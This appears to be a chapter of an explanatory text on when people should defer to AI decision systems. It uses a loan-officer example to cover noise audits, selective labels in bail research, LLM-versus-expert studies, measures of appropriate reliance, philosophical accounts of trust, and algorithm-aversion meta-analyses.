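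An audit like this needs no information about outcomes, which makes it practical but limits what it can prove. If two officers give different estimates for the same file, at least one is wrong, but a model that gives the same estimate every time could still be wrong every time. A rule that refuses every applicant, for example, has no noise. Language models may not even be consistent, since they usually generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently.

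### The judges and their lunch

Some evidence of human inconsistency is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Noise* (Low, 2018) reposts a *Harvard Business Review* article in which Kahneman and colleagues mention the time since a person's last meal as an influence on judgement. The famous example comes from a 2011 paper in which Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The share of favourable rulings began at about 65%, fell almost to zero by the end of a session, and returned to about 65% after a food break.

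If hunger or fatigue caused this, a prisoner's freedom would depend heavily on the time of the hearing. But Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the cases didn't come up in random order. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who win less often, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

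In 2016, Andreas Glöckner also pointed out that favourable rulings take longer than refusals. A judge with only a few minutes left may avoid starting a case that looks long, so the last cases before a break will mostly be quick refusals, even if hunger changes nothing. His simulations showed that this kind of planning could produce a good part of the drop in favourable rulings. The psychologist Daniël Lakens added that the reported effect is about 2 standard deviations, while 0.5 already counts as medium. He argued that if hunger affected people that strongly, everyone would have noticed long ago.

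Hunger may still have some influence on judges. But using the fall in favorable rulings from 65% to nearly zero as the human benchmark sets it far too low, and an AI system could look like an improvement on judges without being one. Even if the whole effect were real, a court could try more frequent breaks before adopting an AI system.

### When the decision hides the outcome

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home to await trial. An algorithm can predict who will fail to return to court, but it is hard to tell whether the algorithm's predictions are better than the judge's, because only released defendants can miss their court date. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

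Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released miss court. An algorithm would also release 70, but the judge released only 55 of them, of whom 8 missed court. The other 15 the algorithm would release stayed in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done. If 2 of them would have missed court, the algorithm's total is 10, which is better than the judge's 14, but if 10 would have, its total is 18, which is worse. The judge may have jailed those 15 because of something they said in the courtroom, so it isn't safe to assume that they resemble the defendants who were released.

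Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City. They used the fact that some judges release more people than others, even though the court assigns judges broadly similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, of whom 16 miss court, and a strict judge releases 60 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 10 miss court. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 80 and jails the 20 it rates riskiest. If 9 of those 20 missed court, then 7 of the remaining 60 did. The algorithm has released as many people as the strict judge, but 7 miss court instead of 10. The researchers know what all 60 did because the lenient judge released them.

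Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce failures by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures. These figures are less secure than the comparison of lenient and strict judges, because they depend partly on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done. They also come from a simulation that always follows the algorithm's ranking, whereas judges in a court could see a score and override it. Still, the comparison with strict judges is good evidence that the judges made avoidable errors. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it outperformed them, as Dawes's imitations of experts had done.

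This result doesn't extend to every algorithm used in court. COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables, but according to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

Like the courts, the baker's lender rarely discovers its mistaken refusals. If it tests the model only on approved loans, the test will miss them too.

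### Language models against professionals

The older comparisons mostly involve formulas that use a few numbers. Language models can read a whole case history, so they can do work that no formula could. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews how these models compare with human experts.

A 2025 study by Nori and colleagues, some of them affiliated with Microsoft, used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A Microsoft system that coordinates language models diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%.

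The physicians were generalists who were not allowed to use a search engine or consult colleagues, and the journal had selected the cases for being extreme. In practice, a generalist who suspected a rare disease would look it up or refer the patient to a specialist. The study therefore shows that the system is far better than an unaided generalist at diagnosing rare, puzzling cases. It doesn't show how the system compares with a hospital, or how either would do with routine complaints such as sore throats, where the main difficulty is spotting the one patient who has something worse.

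Withholding tools from physicians during a test is defensible, because those who can search the web may find the published case, and the test would then measure how well they search. But an AI system that replaced a doctor would replace someone who can use a library and ask colleagues, so a lender or hospital choosing a system also needs a comparison with people working under their usual conditions.

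OpenAI's GDPval test is closer to ordinary work. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks, each requiring a product such as a report, and other professionals graded the results without knowing who had made them. The best model of 2025 did at least as well as the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. Margondai and colleagues note that performance had roughly tripled since the 2024 models, so this score is a poor guide to the models available in late 2026.

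Whether AI or humans perform better can also depend on the time allowed. In a test of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. The two-hour result alone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about a week-long project. The test dates from before 2026, and the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months, so the point at which humans overtake the agents has probably moved.

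Forecasting allows a fairer comparison. People and models can predict the same future event, neither can look up the answer, and the outcome becomes known whatever they predicted. Researchers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that occurs scores $(1 - 0.8)^2 = 0.04$.

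Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, write that language models "compare favorably with many humans" at forecasting. One of the works they cite is ForecastBench, a test by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which the general public, expert forecasters and language models answered the same questions. The experts beat the best model in the original results. Those models are now about two years old, so the order may have changed, but the comparison still depends on which people are the benchmark, because a model can do as well as the public and worse than the experts.

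For someone choosing between an AI and a person, the useful benchmark is whoever would otherwise decide. A baker applying for a loan will get whichever loan officer is on duty, so it matters little to the baker that the lender's best officer would do better than the model. A patient who can't reach a doctor may otherwise rely on a relative's guess, so a system that falls short of specialists could still be a great improvement.

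The lender could look for better officers instead. Dawes often heard this suggestion and replied that critics never produced these better judges. In the bankruptcy study, 9 of the 43 loan officers did beat the simple ratio. But if all the officers had been equally skilled and all the firms equally hard to judge, luck alone would have put about five ahead. The lender would therefore need to test the nine on new firms before relying on them.

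### Whether fewer errors are reason enough

Even when an AI makes fewer errors than people do, its recommendations may not deserve more trust, because errors differ in how much harm they do and whom they harm.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them would default. The officers would approve 30 of the defaulters and refuse 150 good borrowers, making 180 errors. The model would approve 50 of the defaulters and refuse 50 good borrowers, making 100 errors. As before, a default costs the lender $13,500 and a refused good borrower costs it $1,500 in lost profit. The officers' errors would therefore cost the lender $630,000, and the model's errors would cost it $750,000. The lender would lose $120,000 more by following the model, even though the model makes fewer errors. Good borrowers would prefer the model because it refuses a third as many of them.

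The lender may be able to fix this by lowering the risk at which the model recommends refusal. The model would then catch more defaulters but also refuse more good borrowers. Whether its errors would cost less than the officers' depends on how well it ranks applicants. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, distinguish between an algorithm that is more accurate overall and one that is better both at detecting a disease and at ruling it out. They trace the stricter condition to Meehl. An algorithm that meets it does better than people however the two kinds of error are weighted, which gives the performance argument much firmer support.

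A more basic objection is that the outcome researchers measure may differ from the decision's real goal. Dawes faced a version of this objection because grades are a poor substitute for a successful career. He replied that distant outcomes are harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody had shown experts predict them better than formulas do. This reply is convincing if the real goal is simply another fact about the future.

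Some goals aren't facts about the future. *Judging facts, judging norms* notes that courts use predictions of reoffending to help decide bail, sentences and probation. New York's bail law told judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so predicting that comes close to answering the legal question. A sentence should also reflect what the offender deserves, which a forecast can't determine. The study also found that people label the same material differently when asked whether it has certain features than when asked whether it breaks a rule about those features. A model trained on the factual answers can therefore identify the features accurately and still apply the rule differently from the people who wrote it.

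People can sometimes separate values from facts. Dawes recounts a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullets the police should use. Hammond and Adelman, the researchers who helped resolve it, asked policymakers what mattered to them, and ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those points. Combining the ratings with equal weights led to a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause injury than the one in use, and all sides accepted it. This method left the choice of goals to the policymakers. It works when people can state their goals in advance, which a loan officer with a vague sense that the town needs a bakery may find difficult.

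Equal error rates can also hide differences in who is harmed. Suppose that 80% of good applicants run businesses with detailed card records and 20% run businesses that mostly take cash. The officers wrongly refuse 10% of each group. The model wrongly refuses 5% of the first group and 30% of the second, which also comes to 10% overall. Compared with the officers, the model triples the risk of an unfair refusal for owners of cash businesses, such as market stalls.

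Human errors often fall more heavily on some groups too, and it is usually easier to test a model for this than a group of loan officers. The lender can run thousands of past files through the model and compare the groups, though selective labels limit what it can learn about people it refused, since it never saw whether they would have repaid. Accuracy and equality don't always conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce failures to appear in court and racial disparities in jailing at the same time. This objection is a reason for the lender to compare error rates by group before it follows the model, and the comparison may favour the model.

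A model's better average performance also doesn't justify following it in every case. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts, from a man's habits, that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however accurate it usually is. The roadworks may be a similar exception for the baker. Dawes warns that exceptions can harm other people, because a university that admits a student with a low score for some special talent must reject someone with a higher score. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an officer who overrides 10 recommendations does more good than harm only if at least 6 of the overrides are right. Comparing the average accuracy of people and the model doesn't establish whether people can do this.

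Finally, a widely used system repeats its errors. Suppose a baker who would repay a loan applies to five lenders. If each lender's officer wrongly refuses 20% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. If all five lenders use the same model, which wrongly refuses only 10%, the chance that all five refuse is 10%. The model halves the error rate but makes a good borrower roughly 300 times as likely to be refused by every lender. Credit agencies already create some of this risk, because many banks may rely on the same score.

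Real officers have similar training and may share prejudices, so their errors are not independent and the true difference is smaller. Keeping human officers at some of the lenders would not fully solve the problem either. Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social science questions and found that people and models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

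One advantage of a shared error is that developers can correct it for everyone at once. But someone has to notice it first, and selective labels can hide a mistaken refusal. The lender could look for such mistakes by approving a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse, accepting that some will default.

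## Trust, reliance and when it is rational to follow advice

Suppose the lender's tests show that its model judges borrowers better than the officers do. The officer with the baker's file still has to decide whether to follow this recommendation. Whether the officer should follow it depends on how likely the model and the officer each are to be right about this borrower. Whether the officer trusts the model is a separate question, although researchers have often measured trust to find out how well people use advice.

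### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards an adviser, while reliance is what a person does with the advice. Trustworthiness is a property of the adviser, and for now we take it to mean being good enough at the task to deserve trust.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the other two. A loan officer who has seen a sales demonstration may trust a new model and be eager to depend on it, even though the model is poor and the lender never installs it. Another officer correctly suspects that the installed model is poor but relies on it every time because the manager questions every override. A very accurate model is trustworthy even if the only officer who sees its scores dislikes computers and ignores the scores.

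A survey of how much officers trust the model can't establish whether they follow its advice, or whether they should. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people use AI advice well. For example, people may express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

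### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers would say that the officer can rely on a model but can't trust it. They use "rely" more broadly than the experimenters do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, relying on something means planning on the assumption that it will happen, even if you have some doubts.

The debate goes back to Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. On her account, people who trust can be betrayed, while people who merely rely can only be disappointed, as when an alarm clock fails to ring. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) illustrates the difference with a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave the house at nine every Monday but doesn't trust her to leave in the way that a patient trusts a doctor of fifteen years' standing.

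Goodwill is a doubtful test of whether reliance counts as trust. People trust strangers without assuming they have goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Karen Jones later proposed instead that when you count on trustworthy people to do something, they treat that as a reason to do it. Katherine Hawley proposed that trusting people means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it.

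A credit model doesn't obviously do better on these tests than on Baier's. Hatherley argues that AI systems have no motives and that nobody could sensibly blame one for a fatal misdiagnosis, so patients can rely on them but not trust them. Simion and Kelp (2023) disagree, arguing in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its function. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) questions whether a tool can have the kind of obligations that trustworthiness requires.

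Another answer is that there is more than one kind of trust. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind that people can have towards objects. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but doesn't trust it, because they keep testing it.

This dispute hardly affects whether the officer should follow the score, since being willing to depend on the model can be reasonable whatever we call it. It matters more for blame. If the model is wrong, the baker will have to hold the lender or the developer responsible. Nguyen's kind of trust also has a practical drawback, because an officer who has stopped questioning the score has little reason to ask about the roadworks.

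### How far to move towards a number

When the advice is a number, a person can move part of the way towards it. Researchers measure this movement with the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose the officer puts the baker's risk of default at 8%, sees the model's estimate of 14% and settles on 10%. The weight on the advice is (10 − 8)/(14 − 8), or about 0.33, so the officer has moved a third of the way toward the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

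Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of historical events, showed them other students' estimates and let them revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. In the sample question, a person dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and an adviser says 1830. On average, the students gave the advice a weight of 0.27, which in this case would mean revising 1905 to about 1885. Averaging the two estimates would give 1867 or 1868, much closer to the actual date of 1869.

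The canal flatters averaging, because the two errors lie on opposite sides of the truth. But there is a general reason to give advice substantial weight. If two people's errors are independent, equally large on average and not biased in either direction, a weight of 0.5 gives the smallest expected squared error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) likewise treats 50% as the generally rational weight for independent, well-intentioned advice. If one adviser is more accurate, the best weight becomes

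$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{person}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{person}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{AI}}^2}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is an average squared error. If the officer's estimates are typically off by 6 percentage points and the model's by 3, the best weight on the model is 36/(36 + 9), or 0.8. The officer should then move from 8% to 12.8%. The combined estimates would typically be off by about 2.7 points, slightly less than the model's own, so even the weaker judge contributes something.

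However, the officer and the model have usually read much of the same file, so their errors are not fully independent and this calculation overstates the benefit of combining them. The measure is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when the two are close. For example, an officer who starts at 13.9%, sees advice of 14% and ends at 14.2% gets a weight of 3.

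A larger problem is that the weight of advice measures how far someone changed their estimate toward the advice, but not whether they were right to do so. An officer with a weight of 0 may be stubborn, or may have a good reason to ignore the advice, such as knowing about the roadworks.

### Siding with an adviser on a yes-or-no question

The officer must either approve or reject a loan, and so must sometimes choose between their own judgment and the model's prediction. Suppose both the officer and the model predict whether each borrower will default. The model is right with probability $a$, the officer with probability $h$, and their errors are independent.

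They disagree only when exactly one of them is right. The model is right and the officer wrong with probability $a(1-h)$, and the reverse happens with probability $(1-a)h$. So when they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + (1-a)h}$$

If the model is right 90% of the time and the officer 70%, then in 1,000 cases only the model is right in 270 and only the officer is right in 70. They disagree in those 340 cases, and the model is right in about 79% of them, so the officer is usually wrong when the two disagree, despite being right in most cases overall.

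The formula gives more than 50% whenever $a$ is greater than $h$. If the officer knows nothing else, she will be right most often by always siding with the more accurate party. This is the strongest form of the performance argument, and it depends heavily on the officer having no other information.

An officer may be far more accurate on some cases than on others. Suppose officers are right 95% of the time on files where they have found a specific, documented reason for the missed payments, while the model is still right 90% of the time. The model is then right in only 32% of disagreements on these files, so the officer should override it.

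The 79% figure is an average over two kinds of disagreement, and the model is much more reliable in one than in the other. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants would default, and that the accuracy figures of 90% for the model and 70% for the officer apply equally to defaulters and good borrowers. The model predicts default and the officer predicts repayment for 27 of the defaulters and 63 of the good borrowers, so the model is right in only 30% of these disagreements. When the model predicts repayment and the officer predicts default, the model is right 97% of the time.

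Refusal is still the officer's better choice for the first group, even though the model's prediction is probably wrong, because their 30% risk of default is far above the lender's 10% limit.

People and models often make the same mistakes. In the example, independent errors would make both wrong in 30 cases out of 1,000. If they are both wrong in 80 instead, the model alone is right in 220 cases and the officer alone in 20, so the model is right in 92% of disagreements. This gives the officer less reason to override the model. Agreement also becomes less reassuring, because when the two agree, they are right 89% of the time instead of 95%.

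### Measures of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance is the level of reliance that would give the best expected result with the information the person has. Experimenters have found it hard to measure. Simple measures, such as how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, don't account for whether the advice was good.

A common alternative counts people as over-relying when they end up with the AI's wrong answer and under-relying when they reject its correct answer. Raees and Papangelis found this approach in 10 of their 22 studies. But if a loan officer and the model both predict from the start that a borrower will repay, and the borrower defaults, this method counts the officer as over-relying. The officer would have made the same mistake without the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when the person's first answer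 matches the advice.

Another 10 studies record people's first answers and look only at cases where either the person or the model was right, but not both. Suppose an officer is wrong and the model right in 40 cases, and the officer switches to the model's answer in 30 of them. In another 20 cases the officer is right and the model wrong, and the officer switches in 12. The officer has accepted 75% of the good advice and 60% of the bad, which means the officer can tell them apart only slightly better than chance.

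This is more informative, but the officer is still judged in hindsight. Someone who cannot tell when a 90% accurate model is wrong should follow it every time. They will then follow a wrong answer in one case out of ten, and the experimenter will call this over-reliance even though no better policy was available.

All these measures also require a correct answer to compare with. Raees and Papangelis note that there often isn't one for generative AI. If a language model drafts the officer's written justification and the officer keeps half of it, it is unclear how much the officer should have kept.

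### How often to follow, and in which cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, aim to measure reliance without judging it in hindsight. They note that in many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow it too little. Yet under the usual definition of reliance, most of their losses come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they follow it too much.

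Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose the occasions. Their framework uses these quantities:

- The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer.
- The *rational baseline* is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following the person.
- The *rational benchmark* is again the expected result of an ideal decision-maker, who here chooses between the two answers after seeing the case. How often this decision-maker picks the AI's answer is the appropriate reliance level.

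Suppose the lender knows the outcome of 100 loans on which its model and an officer disagreed. The model was right in 70 and the officer in 30. The officer can see whether each business keeps detailed card records. The model was right in 55 of the 60 cases where the business keeps such records, and in 15 of the 40 where it mostly takes cash.

Always following the model gives a baseline of 70 correct decisions. The ideal decision-maker follows it only for businesses with card records, which gives a benchmark of 55 + 25 = 80 correct decisions. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 60%, the share of businesses with card records.

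Another officer also follows the model in 60% of disagreements but picks them at random. This officer is right in 60% of the 70 cases where the model is right and in 40% of the 30 where it is wrong, which makes 42 + 12 = 54 correct decisions. The officer's reliance level is perfect, but the result is much worse than the 70 correct decisions that blind deference would give.

To separate the two kinds of failure, Guo and colleagues calculate the best result anyone could achieve while following the AI as often as this person did. If $R$ is the benchmark, $R_0$ the baseline, $R_m$ the best result at the person's reliance level and $B$ the person's actual result, then

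$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Both are measured in units of the gap between baseline and benchmark, which here is 10 correct decisions.

| Officer's policy | Disagreements in which the officer follows the AI | Correct | Best possible at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
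|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow for card businesses only | 60 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow | 100 | 70 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow at random | 60 | 54 | 80 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Follow often, with some skill | 80 | 72 | 75 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Telling the officer in the third row to trust the model more would help, but only up to 70 correct decisions. To do better, the officer needs to know where the model tends to fail.

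Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, Lai and Tan asked participants to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering their answers. People working with the AI therefore had almost no chance of outperforming the AI alone.

In another study, Bansal and colleagues used questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People using the AI did better than people or the AI alone. They followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, and the researchers suspected that this over-reliance was limiting their performance. The reanalysis found that the extra reliance accounted for very little of the gap between participants and the ideal decision-maker. Most of the gap came from following the AI on the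 wrong questions.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have improved how often people followed the AI without helping them see when it was wrong.

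The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper limit, which in effect lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the outcomes of the cases it is judging. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases. The framework also covers only a choice between two answers, so it doesn't apply to an officer who settles on a risk halfway between them.

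### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers also disagree about what should happen to your own reasons once you learn what a better judge thinks. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that if you conscientiously judge that someone is more likely than you to reach the truth, their belief should replace your own reasons on the question rather than be added to them. She adapts this idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Hatherley quotes a similar view about medicine from Bjerring and Busch, who hold that doctors should align their verdicts with any source they know to be more accurate and reliable.

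The main argument for replacement is that mixing in your own judgement tends to make decisions worse. If a model is right 90% of the time and an officer 70%, an officer with no special information who occasionally overrides the model will be right less than 90% of the time. The officer may also count the same evidence twice. The model's 14% risk estimate for the baker already accounts for the late payments, so raising it because of them would be a mistake.

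The rival view is that an authority's judgement is strong evidence that you should add to whatever else you know. Suppose the officer consults a second model that is right 80% of the time. The first model predicts default, while the second model and the officer predict repayment. Assume that their errors are independent and that default and repayment are equally likely at the start. The first model's 90% accuracy gives odds of 9 to 1, the second model's 80% gives 4 to 1, and the officer's 70% gives 7 to 3. Without the officer's view, the probability of default is 9/(9 + 4), or 69%. With it, the odds for repayment multiply to about 9.3 (4 × 7/3), and the probability of default falls to 49%. On these assumptions, discarding the officer's view changes the prediction from repayment to default.

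Jennifer Lackey also objects to replacement because people who have set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous. A loan officer who had done this would accept an estimated 95% default risk for the most creditworthy business in town, even if the figure came from a misplaced decimal point.

Zagzebski's supporters can reply that people are bad at combining advice with their own reasons. The students in Yaniv's study gave other people's estimates a weight of only 0.27, even though they had no general reason to think themselves better judges. Someone who gives their own reasons that much extra weight may do better by setting them aside.

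The card and cash example suggests that an officer who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones should defer, because deferring gives 70 correct decisions rather than 54. An officer who sees a cue that the model has missed should use it. The double-counting argument doesn't apply to the roadworks if the model had no information about them.

### How a novice recognises an expert

All of this assumes that the officer knows how accurate the model is. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) examines how a novice could judge the accuracy of human experts. Novices by definition lack the knowledge to check experts' claims directly, so when two experts disagree, a novice has to choose between them on indirect evidence.

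Goldman considers several kinds of evidence a novice can use to decide which expert to trust. The novice can listen to the experts argue and notice who answers objections more convincingly. They can ask whether other experts agree, look at credentials and other people's appraisals, and consider whether an expert stands to gain from a particular answer. They can also check how often each expert has been right before.

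Some of the evidence people use to judge an expert is weaker when the adviser is an AI. A language model can argue just as fluently when it is wrong, so skill in argument is a poor guide to whether it is right. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they are repeating a common source, and several models may agree because they were trained on much the same text. Test scores serve as a model's credentials, but the company that publishes them usually sells the model.

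Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. You don't need to understand astronomy to check whether an eclipse happened when an astronomer said it would. Likewise, a loan officer doesn't need to understand a model with thousands of variables to check its predictions against which borrowers repaid.

### What a track record can supply

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) develop this idea for people and AI working together. They argue that the past success of a way of making decisions is evidence that it is reliable, and that this evidence can help justify accepting its results. A lender could therefore have good reason to act on the model's predictions without an explanation of any of them.

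A detailed record can help more, as in the card and cash example, where the officer went from 70 correct decisions to 80 by knowing where the model had failed before. Nobody needed to know why it did badly with cash businesses. The lender could also use the record to get the figures for the disagreement formula, separately for recommended approvals and refusals, but only if it learns the outcomes of enough loans it would otherwise have refused.

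But a record covers past cases, and the officer has to decide about a new one. Ferrario and colleagues point out that measuring performance requires the correct answer, which nobody has at the time of the decision. They add that it is unclear how long a model will keep succeeding once the data or the people change. If the model has been updated, the record may also describe a system the lender no longer uses.

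Choosing the relevant past cases can also be difficult. The baker could be grouped with small businesses, bakeries, borrowers with late payments or borrowers whose street was closed. The model's accuracy may differ between these groups, and the most relevant group is likely to be the smallest. Suppose the lender finds four earlier borrowers whose late payments coincided with roadworks, and the model was right about all four. A model no better than a coin toss on such cases would still get all four right one time in sixteen.

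If an explanation showed that the score depended heavily on the late payments and that the model had no information about the street, the officer would have a reason to doubt this particular 14%, even with no comparable case in the record.

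## Whether people prefer advice from a person or a machine

People often choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term *algorithm aversion* for this habit. Suppose a model put a florist's risk of default at 4% last month, and the florist never made a single payment. If a loan officer now ignores the model's 14% estimate for a baker because of the florist, many psychologists would call it algorithm aversion. *Algorithm appreciation* is the tendency to follow identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) takes this definition from a 2019 paper by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore.

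Later researchers often use "aversion" to mean any preference for human advice, even when nobody knows which adviser is better. Aversion in this looser sense is not necessarily a mistake.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In the first of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They were given eight facts about each past student, such as test scores and work experience, and had to predict how well the student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model also predicted this from the same facts.

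Before the main task, one group made 15 predictions and learned the true results. A second group saw 15 of the model's predictions with the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would count for all ten new students. Each counted prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth earned them $1.

The model outperformed the people in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who shrugs off choosing a slow route but hesitates to use a GPS again after it chooses one. People favoring their own predictions can't fully explain the pattern, because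 it also appeared in a study where the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions.

Logg, Minson and Moore seemed to find the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, saw some advice and could then revise their estimate. Everyone saw the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

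The two results are compatible. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, and Dietvorst's participants were also more willing to use the model if they had not seen it perform. The tasks also differed, because Logg's participants could move part of the way towards the advice, whereas Dietvorst's had to let the model make all ten predictions or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a follow-up by Dietvorst's team, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts.

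Professionals may be harder to persuade than the students and online workers in these studies. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field. Aversion can also depend on what the advice recommends. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, AI advice to invest had no significant effect on how expert investors rated an opportunity. The experts thought a sound recommendation to invest required tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, and that AI couldn't use it well. They did not treat human advice this way. If loan officers think the same way, they will accept the model's refusals, including mistaken ones, and re-examine its approvals.

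### Two meta-analyses

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and also see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. (Both figures are Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples.)

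The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* divides the results into four groups. The table shows them after the researchers removed eight outliers. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI, and the last column gives the range in which the results of about 80% of similar new studies should fall.

| AI seems more capable | Personal treatment seems necessary | Average d | Expected range |
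|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

People would be expected to prefer the adviser they consider more capable. The second row is more informative because there people wanted a human even though they thought AI was better at the task. The ranges are wide, so a new study that meets both conditions for appreciation could still find mild aversion. Qin and colleagues also tested the simpler idea that people like AI for analytical tasks and dislike it for emotional ones, but it did not predict appreciation.

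MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. A loan application could belong in either group, because the loan officer may see it as a matter of sorting through thousands of variables, while the baker applying wants to tell a person about the roadworks.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments involving 76,142 people. The average effect was −0.21, a small aversion to AI. The aversion shrank over the years, especially in judgements of competence and performance, and was close to zero in the most recent studies. It was also smaller in more realistic experiments.

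The −0.21 average is therefore a poor guide to attitudes in late 2026, because it includes reactions to systems that few people still use. Findings also conflict. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots and other embodied AI, whereas Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body.

### How the design of a study changes the answer

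Qin and colleagues found more appreciation of AI in studies where each participant saw only one kind of adviser than in studies where the same people judged both. For example, a researcher could ask every loan officer to choose between advice from a senior colleague and advice from a model, which invites a comparison. Or the researcher could give all the officers the same 14% estimate, tell half of them it came from the colleague and the other half it came from the model, and measure how far each group moves towards it. No officer in the second study sees the alternative, and an estimate that looks reasonable may be persuasive whatever its source.

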